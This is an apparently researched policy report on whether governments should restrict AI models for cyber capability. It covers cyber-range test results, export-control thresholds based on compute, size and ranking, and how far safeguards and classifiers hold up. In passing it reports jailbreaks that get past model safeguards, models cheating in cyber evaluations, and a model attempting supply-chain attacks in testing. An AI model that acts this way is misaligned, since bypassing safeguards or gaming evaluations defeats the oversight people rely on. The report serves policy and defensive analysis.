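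The best reply draws on Epoch AI's distinction between finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit, the code or input that takes advantage of it. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But Epoch found Mythos Preview clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Some comparisons had not shown this gap because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview or benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Krikorian himself grants that the newer models had not been shown to equal Mythos. In June 2026, then, the premise was sound for developing exploits but doubtful for finding flaws, which is most of what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report.

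Even a real lead may be too short for a restriction to accomplish much. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that ran the tests, believes attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Any laboratory that builds a better general model may therefore acquire them without trying. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it cheaply. AISI estimated that one long test run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the less capable open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

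Krikorian concedes that an export control can provide "friction and time". Supporters reply that defenders need both, and AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a period for preparation. Defenders can do a lot in a few months. The NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Smaller projects move more slowly. Krikorian reports that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them.

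Feith offers evidence that export controls can hold a country back for years. He credits American and Dutch restrictions since 2019 with keeping China from the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those controls work because very few companies can build the machines, whereas several can build a frontier model. Restricting one model for its capability is therefore easier to justify as a delay of some months, accompanied by a plan for what defenders will do in that time. The official who wanted Fable 5 locked down until the government had hardened its own systems made this kind of argument.

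The harm to defenders is the hardest part of the argument to assess. Mozilla's Firefox team used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 bugs in a single release. Epoch AI also cites a report from Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorized break-in attempts) in under three weeks. A worldwide ban takes this help away from companies in allied countries and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software.

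Supporters can answer that the government can license trusted defenders, as Lutnick did on June 26, and that attackers would gain more from unrestricted access than defenders would. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The evidence at the time was mixed. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC's November report of more AI-assisted attacks strengthens Chismon's case, but the attackers it described used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and requiring a license for Mythos would do little to stop either.

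This premise therefore plausibly supports restricting exports to particular countries or customers, if defenders can get licenses quickly. It gives only weak support for an order like the one in June, which initially cut off everyone, including defenders Anthropic had already vetted.

### How evaluators test capability

Evaluators can test directly whether a model has a dangerous ability, instead of inferring it from the amount of computing power used to train it. The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each challenge tests one skill in isolation.

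Testing a model on a cyber range, a simulated network of computers, is closer to a real attack. The model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Evaluators give it a goal, such as taking control of the whole network, and record how far it gets. Booz Allen, an American defense contractor, bases its Cyber Weapon Index on network traffic, computer logs and intrusion alarms, so a model gets no credit for merely claiming to have broken in.

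Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared two OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither solved any challenge in the top tier. Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

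None of these tests measures marginal uplift, because the model works alone. In an uplift study, researchers give two similar groups the same task and the same ordinary tools, but let only one group use the model. The uplift is the difference in their results. Such studies come closest to testing the first premise of the argument, but they are slow, and their results depend on who takes part. A government would learn little from a study of computer science students about what a model adds to a foreign intelligence service.

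### The UK AI Security Institute's results in 2026

Cyber range results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) are the clearest public record of how fast these abilities grew during 2026. Its first prominent range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

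The network was an easy target because AISI had planted weaknesses in it, the model started with access to it, and nobody was defending it. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that range's network, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

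A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version finished The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one and solved Cooling Tower for the first time.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network followed many standard defensive practices, and AISI planted no route through it, so models had to find their own. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that both models had succeeded in every completed run.

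| Results published | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
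| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Both did what AISI called original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its ranges before.

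The test still differed from an attack on a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the result does not show whether the models could escape detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Because of a setup error, the models also started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, like an intruder who already had a foothold, although they had no passwords. AISI has not yet run the range with other developers' models, so the results show that the two Astra models are highly capable, but not that they are ahead of Anthropic's or Google's models.

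### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

Some developers sort their own models into risk levels. OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework, and its highest level for cybersecurity is "Critical". A model can reach that level in either of two ways:

- It finds previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develops working exploits for them, at all levels of severity and without human help.
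- It devises and carries out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from beginning to end, when a person has given it only a general goal.

Both standards are absolute, and neither mentions what competitors' models can do. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level. The model had a perfect score on a public exploit development test and had found exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November.

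AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the rating, and they are most relevant to whether the models can carry out a new attack from beginning to end. Outside tests show less clearly how far the models can exploit "many" critical systems, since GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's top-tier challenges.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" but still sold it, with tighter safeguards on high-risk cybersecurity help and a more permissive version reserved for approved security users. OpenAI treats extreme capability as a reason for stronger protections, while a government applying the capability criterion would treat it as a reason to withhold the model. The rating alone is not enough to choose between those policies. It would also be an awkward basis for an export control, because OpenAI writes the standard and applies it to its own product. A developer that expected a high rating to lead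 to restrictions would have a reason to rate its models lower. The US government has its own threshold, a classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

### What capability tests miss

A test can understate what a model is able to do, which evaluators call under-elicitation. One common cause is a limit on the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that the model may read and write. AISI caps its standard cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate the length of task they can handle. AISI allows 100 million tokens on the ranges, and it found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

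A model's measured capability also depends on the software that connects it to its tools. In Booz Allen's ranking, Mythos scored 80, while Grok-4.5 scored 49, GPT-5.6 Sol 46 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 38. On the harder attack test, which gave the models no stolen password, only Mythos broke in. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that inexpensive software of this kind removed those differences. A government that had restricted Mythos for its apparent lead would have based its decision partly on how well the evaluators had equipped the other models.

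A model's failure is therefore much weaker evidence than its success. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) says it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI likewise calls the Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling". Success can also mislead, because a model that cheats may pass without having the skill being tested. In July AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to read the record of what the model did as well as its score.

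Switching off the safeguards removes another source of under-elicitation and is the right way to test the capability criterion. Such a test shows what a foreign intelligence service could do with stolen weights, which it could run without Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers. The tested model is also close to what some approved customers receive. The test does not show what an ordinary foreign subscriber can do, because subscribers use the model with its safeguards on. A government that restricts hosted access because of such a test is assuming that users will get past the safeguards, and it needs separate evidence for that.

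### A model that is better at defense than attack

AI cyber abilities are dual use, meaning the same skill serves attackers and defenders. During a two-week exercise, staff at the AI Security Institute had frontier models search a copy of the institute's research platform for configuration mistakes, as an intruder could also have done. The models found several real problems, which the staff fixed.

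Suppose a developer builds a model that finds and patches software flaws better than any other but seldom writes a working exploit. It would not meet OpenAI's "Critical" standard, which requires exploits or completed attacks. Compared with other models, it would be exceptional if the government looked at finding flaws, but not if it looked at carrying out attacks. A rule that covers "exceptional cyber capability" without naming a task could therefore be read to include or exclude this model.

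Marginal uplift depends on who has the model. A list of flaws found by the model could be extremely valuable to a military intelligence service with its own exploit writers, but of little use to a criminal who cannot write exploits. The criminal might, however, be able to give the list to another model that is better at attacks. According to Anthropic, the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit in the Amazon report. That exploit may have been unusually easy, but the example shows why evaluators should test a model together with the other tools an attacker could use.

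The sensible rule is to restrict such a model only if that combination can carry out a serious attack that the user could not otherwise manage. Skill at finding flaws should not be enough, because defenders would be hurt most by losing this model. However, the rule may let a hostile intelligence service use the model to find flaws for its own specialists to exploit. A government worried about that could deny the model to that service or country and leave it available to everyone else who has software to repair.

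## Thresholds set by training compute, size and ranking

Capability tests can take months to build and may still understate what a model can do, so officials writing an export rule may prefer a number that the developer knows before anyone tests the model. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Another is size, measured by the number of weights, or parameters. Officials can also use a model's place in a ranking, which is based on tests that others have already run.

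Engineers commonly estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens in its training text, and then by six. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26.

A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, so it finds out early whether it will need a license. Cheating is harder than on a capability test, because large training runs leave chip records and electricity bills, while a developer that wants a low test score can let its model perform badly. A compute threshold also covers dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for. American officials also had a legal reason to favor it, because the 2018 export-control law calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", a phrase quoted in the Bureau of Industry and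 Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

Training compute is an imperfect threshold because it measures the resources used to build a model rather than what the model can do. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and produce very different models if one has better data or methods. A compute threshold also is not tied to any dangerous task, so it cannot distinguish a model that writes exploits from one that makes films. BIS attributed progress in AI only "partly" to increases in computing power and data.

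### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the Framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights, under control number 4E091. The control covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). The count included pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and all later training. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the threshold at about double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, so BIS was mainly aiming at the next generation.

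BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's basic design and supporting code, and a rival can work out the rest more easily than it can train new weights.

Sending these weights to any foreign country required a license. BIS wanted a worldwide requirement because Chinese companies had reportedly used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy American chips, and weights are much easier to move than chips. Whether a recipient could get the weights depended mainly on where it had its headquarters. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* lists 18 favored destinations, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. A company based in one of them, or in the United States, could receive the weights under a license exception if it stored them in a secure facility outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo.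 For recipients based anywhere else, BIS would review license applications with a presumption of denial. An Indian hospital chain therefore faced the same presumption as a Chinese laboratory, although the rule's chip provisions treated India far more generously than China.

The rule could also cover weights from foreign laboratories if they had trained the models on chips subject to US controls. Fine-tuning such a model, or compressing its weights by storing them less precisely, did not remove the control. BIS warned American cloud companies to check whether customers based outside the favored countries planned to export models they were training on the companies' machines.

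The rules for staff were much more lenient than those in the June 2026 order against Anthropic. BIS waived the deemed-export requirement for permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a favored destination, so a British engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office could have kept working with the weights.

### Open weights and a line that moves

Open-weight models were exempt because published technology falls outside the EAR. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that the rule "does not in any way inhibit the publication" of open weights.

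BIS also took account of the models that foreigners could already download. The rule exempted a closed model from the license requirement if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. For example, if matching the best open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no license, even though it exceeded the original threshold.

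The rule thus still relied on measuring capability, which its drafters had tried to avoid. A developer could ask BIS to decide, or compare its own model with the best open one using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute. The institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

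The wording creates a problem when open-weight developers become more efficient. A foreign laboratory might find a method that needs less compute and publish an excellent model trained with only 2 × 10^25 operations. If BIS treats that figure as the number of operations needed, the threshold stays at 10^26. An American company that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train an equally good closed model must still apply for a license, while customers abroad can download the foreign model for free. Comparing benchmark scores directly would have avoided this problem.

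Models built on open weights had their own limit. A company could train a published model further and keep the result private without coming under 4E091, as long as the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. If that model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, a company could add up to 5 × 10^25.

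*The Open Weight Paradox* goes too far in arguing that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. A closed model well ahead of every open one would still have needed a license, and BIS thought the risk of theft or diversion might be greatest for such models. But the rule did create an odd incentive to publish weights, because a developer could lawfully release them to everyone even if it could not send them to one carefully vetted hospital in India.

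### From non-enforcement to rescission

Exporters were to begin complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) recounts. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told BIS's enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The control on weights never took practical effect, so nobody knows how well its moving threshold would have worked.

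Replacing the Diffusion Rule took much longer than shelving it. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government had stated in its regulatory agenda that the final rule would rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and set up "a more streamlined framework".

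When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, 4E091 was still formally in the regulations, but it would have been of little use to him because the Diffusion Rule did not restrict hosted access. The rule's conditions for approved data centers abroad expressly allowed them to offer hosted models, unless the government later restricted the same service from computers in the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally ended the control on model weights with an interim final rule on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster lists that control, 4E091, among the provisions BIS removed, along with several of the license exceptions. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and still applies its control on foreign-made advanced chips worldwide. BIS did not mention model weights in its announcement. It is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

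### China's Announcement No. 48

China proposed a training-compute threshold a month before the United States deleted its own. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporters could still sell restricted technologies abroad if they followed the licensing rules.

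The fullest account of the AI entries comes from Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*. The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- Its capability is among the top ten in the world.

The size test can catch models that fall far below the compute threshold. Many large models now use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and only the parameters in use add to the training compute. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but China would still restrict the model for its size. Size is also easier to verify than compute, because an inspector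 can count the parameters in a file without reconstructing how the developer trained the model.

The ranking test is a relative version of the capability criterion. It can catch a small, efficient model that the compute and size tests miss. But the result depends on which list officials consult, and rankings can be fragile. Cheap software erased the differences between models in Booz Allen's ranking of cyber abilities. A top-ten list also always includes ten models, regardless of how many are dangerous.

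Agents have separate thresholds. Under one set of conditions, the draft would restrict technology that can do any of the following:

- break a task into a chain of 20 or more subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing it up and 90% success on the subtasks
- coordinate at least 60 agents at once, with at least 85% consistency and in no more than twice the time a single agent needs
- work with at least 200 outside tools, choosing correctly at least 90% of the time and succeeding at least 90% of the time when it combines three or more

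These are performance tests, so a developer has to run the system to know whether it meets the threshold. But they don't set a difficulty level for the tasks, so 20 steps of planning a holiday could count as much as 20 steps of breaking into a bank.

Other entries depend on purpose or training data. China would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. This roughly separates attack from defense, though a general-purpose model may do both. The draft would also prohibit exports of high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defense or central government work. It would prohibit exports of models trained on what Chinese rules call "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on less sensitive "important data". These data entries could cover even a weak model,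 because they protect the data it was trained on.

### What counts as an export under China's draft

The draft would not affect most ordinary customers. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and developers could still put lightweight models on devices abroad. Rong says the restrictions would apply when a company transfers ownership of the technology, licenses it for use abroad, comes under foreign control, or installs an unpublished restricted model on servers overseas. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that the proposals cover overseas deployment but exclude access through programming interfaces.

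This emphasis on ownership makes sense after the case of Manus, a Chinese-built agent. Its developer moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials blocked the sale in April 2026. With the new catalogue, companies would know in advance which technologies they need permission to sell in this way.

Technology that developers have made public, through open-source releases or academic papers, is exempt. For several of China's best-known models, this exemption matters more than the thresholds. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters, but only ERNIE 5.0 would clearly need permission, because it is the only one that is fully closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size threshold, but Rong places it in the world's top ten. It would still be exempt because DeepSeek has published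 the complete weights.

China would apply its thresholds without the American tiers of favored and disfavored countries. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine management that targets no specific country. Thresholds without country tiers are simpler to administer, but officials would distinguish a sale to a friendly buyer from a sale to a rival's military only when they consider the license.

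Comments on the draft closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies before making them, a lighter duty that took effect at once. In June, Anthropic was given neither a public draft to comment on nor a lighter interim duty.

### Three models under the two rules

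The invented figures below show how the two rules would classify models with unpublished weights. The American column describes 4E091 as BIS wrote it.

| Model | Training operations | Parameters | US entry 4E091 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed model | 5 × 10^26 | 3 trillion | License needed, unless open models have caught up | Restricted |
| Small model distilled from it | 2 × 10^24 | 30 billion | No license needed | Restricted only if in the world's top ten |
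| Model that improves with computing at use time | 6 × 10^25 | 1 trillion | No license needed | Restricted only if in the world's top ten |

Both rules work best on the large closed model. If it is ahead of all others, its weights are valuable to a rival state, and both governments would want a say in whether they are exported. But the rules would also cover a model trained with the same compute to generate video, or one whose developer used that compute badly. The American rule's comparison with open models could have exempted the badly trained model. China's draft has no equivalent exemption, because a model is covered if it meets any one of the tests.

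The distilled model is the clearest example of a model that both rules can miss. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that the American count of operations included later training such as fine-tuning but left out the collection and curation of training data. Under that wording, the computation used to train the large model would not count toward the small model's total, and arguably neither would the computation the large model used to write the training data. The small model's total is one-fiftieth of the threshold. It will usually be weaker overall than the large model, but it might keep most of the large model's skill at one dangerous task.

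BIS would have had a weak argument that distillation modifies controlled weights, since the small model has new weights. China's ranking test would cover the model if its general performance were high enough, but a model specialized in writing exploits could easily rank outside a general top ten. The draft's separate entry for malicious-code technology fits such a model better, but a developer could cite the exemption for lightweight models that run on users' own devices.

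The third model gains ability after training. It may reason at length before answering, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one. Neither rule's compute test counts the operations this takes, although the effect can be large, as Mythos Preview's results on the cyber ranges suggested. The same weights can therefore be fairly harmless to a buyer with a few chips and dangerous to one with a data center, and a figure fixed when training ends cannot describe both situations.

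China's agent tests partly deal with this, because they measure a working system with its planning, tools and teams of agents. But they help only when the exporter supplies that system, and a foreign buyer with the weights could build its own. Controls on chips may matter more, since they limit how much computing power the buyer can use to run the model. The American rule of November 2026 addresses this problem, even though BIS deleted the entry for weights in the same document.

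Because of these errors, compute and size alone are poor grounds for restricting a model. Compute and size are more useful for deciding which models the government should test first, because wasting some evaluators' time on an unnecessary test does less harm than a company losing its foreign business to a mistaken export ban. Officials would still need another way to find distilled models, such as requiring developers to report which large model they used as the teacher.

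### Whether safeguards change the result

A developer could not avoid either rule's compute or size threshold by improving its classifiers or refusal training. This is reasonable for exported weights because the buyer can remove those safeguards.

The American rule did require protections against theft. A company storing controlled weights abroad under the license exception had to keep them on machines that held no other organization's data. It also had to limit how fast information could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. The rule also called for logs of how customers used the models, which could help expose misuse. Meeting these conditions affected where the weights could go but did not change the model's classification.

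China's draft addresses misuse by naming the technology in its entries on malicious code and flaw-finding. Its thresholds for large models apply regardless of how well a developer safeguards its model. Neither the jailbreak that led to the June order nor Anthropic's fix would have changed the model's status under either government's thresholds.

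## Inadequate safeguards as a reason to restrict

A government applies the safeguard criterion when it restricts a model because the developer's protections do not reliably stop people from misusing the model's dangerous abilities.

Whether safeguards are adequate depends on what harm they should prevent, whom they should stop, and who has shown that they work. A model that never helps an amateur write ransomware may still help specialists who have spent a week looking for a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) therefore advises developers to state which attackers they have in mind, from novices to advanced persistent threat groups (skilled teams, often backed by a state, that can stay inside a network for months). It also advises them to state what tools, skills and resources an attack would require.

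The June letter to Anthropic rested partly on a fear of foreign military intelligence, the hardest kind of attacker to stop with safeguards. An intelligence service can pay specialists to search for a jailbreak for months, while an amateur criminal is much less able to find one, at least until somebody publishes it. Safeguards that cost $1,000 to defeat might stop the amateur but would barely slow the intelligence service.

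### Three standards of adequacy

Officials could require any of the following:

- no known bypass, meaning that nobody has found a way past the safeguards
- no dangerous uplift, meaning that no known bypass lets an attacker do serious harm that other available tools would not
- acceptable remaining risk, meaning that the harm officials still expect, with all the safeguards working as well as they do, is below a level stated in advance

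The no-known-bypass standard is the easiest to apply, because one working jailbreak is enough to show that a model fails it. Every current model would fail. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why. Developers teach a model what to refuse with examples, from which it learns an approximate boundary between requests it should answer and requests it should refuse. Better examples make the boundary more accurate, but no set of examples covers every way of wording a request, so the model still answers some harmful ones. Classifiers have the same weakness because they also learn from examples.

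This standard would also penalize developers for testing their models. A developer that pays researchers to attack its model will learn of bypasses that would remain unknown if nobody had tested it. Researchers might also hesitate to report a jailbreak if doing so could cause everyone to lose access to the model.

Anthropic relied on the no-dangerous-uplift standard when it defended Fable 5 by saying that weaker models could do everything described in the Amazon report. To check such a claim, officials have to reproduce the jailbreak, see what it unlocks, and try the same task with other tools. That takes longer than watching a demonstration, and the result can change when another company releases a better model. The standard also covers only reported jailbreaks, and an intelligence service that finds one has no reason to report it.

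A standard of acceptable remaining risk also accounts for undiscovered jailbreaks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the leading developers' own policies as protocols for keeping risks "at an acceptable level". A government might apply the same idea by limiting the number of extra attacks a model causes. Suppose that 1,000 customers a year try to use a model for serious cyberattacks, that 2% of them get past the safeguards, and that one in ten of those carries out an attack they couldn't have managed without the model. The model then causes about two extra attacks a year. If the government's limit is one, the developer can comply by halving the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, or by vetting customers well enough to turn away half of the would-be attackers.

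These figures are invented. The main problem with the standard is that nobody has good real figures. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, found that their safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. The AI Security Institute has published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse (February 2025) and an example of a safety case for them (May 2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, so a reader can at least see which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

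The no-dangerous-uplift standard is the most workable for an urgent decision about one reported jailbreak, because officials can quickly test whether it is met. The standard of acceptable remaining risk is better suited to a review before release, when evaluators have time to examine all the safeguards together.

### The layers of protection

Developers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) calls the field "nascent" and documents the methods Forum members use, including their known limitations.

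Refusal training changes the model itself. Trainers give the model dangerous requests and reward it for declining them, so that it declines similar requests later. This costs little to run, but it leaves the dangerous ability in place, and a jailbreak can make that ability usable again.

Some classifiers check the model's written reasoning or the numerical activity inside it as it works, in addition to requests and answers. An attacker then has to get past both the model's training and the classifiers.

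The developer can also monitor past use for patterns, such as one account returning to the same forbidden subject, and close the account. Monitoring can reveal misuse that no single message would show, but an attacker may already have the answer by then.

Customer vetting limits who can use the model. Banks have long had to check their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules, and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for expanding similar checks in AI based on risk. Good vetting lets a developer relax the other layers, which is how Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. Vetting fails when an approved customer resells access or loses a password.

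Developers can guard against theft of the weights by encrypting them, restricting which employees can reach them and watching for unusual transfers. Once thieves have the weights, the other layers of safeguards no longer constrain them. Removing dangerous material from the training data is one safeguard that stays with the weights. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but did not necessarily survive further training by a user.

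If three layers of safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. In practice the failures are related, because a disguise that fools the model may well fool a classifier trained on similar examples. A developer therefore has to test the whole system instead of multiplying its layers' failure rates together and presenting the result as evidence.

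### Classifiers and the safety margin

Cybersecurity is particularly difficult for classifiers because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers are designed to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
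| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, authorized break-in tests, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

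Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls these blocked requests the "safety margin", and it made Fable 5's margin larger than any earlier model's. A larger margin catches more of the harmful requests that look almost innocent, but it also blocks more programmers who are only trying to fix their own code.

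Anthropic uses the safety margin to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak unblocks something inside the margin, or sometimes an ambiguous request, without reaching the harmful behavior the classifiers are meant to stop. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one harmful behavior, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. Anthropic regards every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

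Others disagreed. Lawrence reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, which would make it far more serious than a minor jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a separate dispute, in which a hacker said he had jailbroken the model shortly after launch and Anthropic denied it. Several outside experts quoted by CyberScoop agreed with Anthropic on the main point, saying nobody had shown they could get past the safeguards to the dangerous new abilities that worried officials. The experts' view fits the published details better, but the officials have not published their evidence.

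The term "universal jailbreak" has no fixed meaning. CNAS uses it for a jailbreak that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated subjects. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A developer could truthfully report no universal jailbreak under one definition and have several under the other, so an export rule that used the term would have to define it.

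### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about 1% of the 10,098 flagged requests are harmful.

Although the classifier in this example is very accurate, nearly all the requests it flags are harmless, because harmful requests are so rare. For even half of the flagged requests to be harmful, the developer would have to cut the share of harmless requests that get flagged from 1% to about 0.01%.

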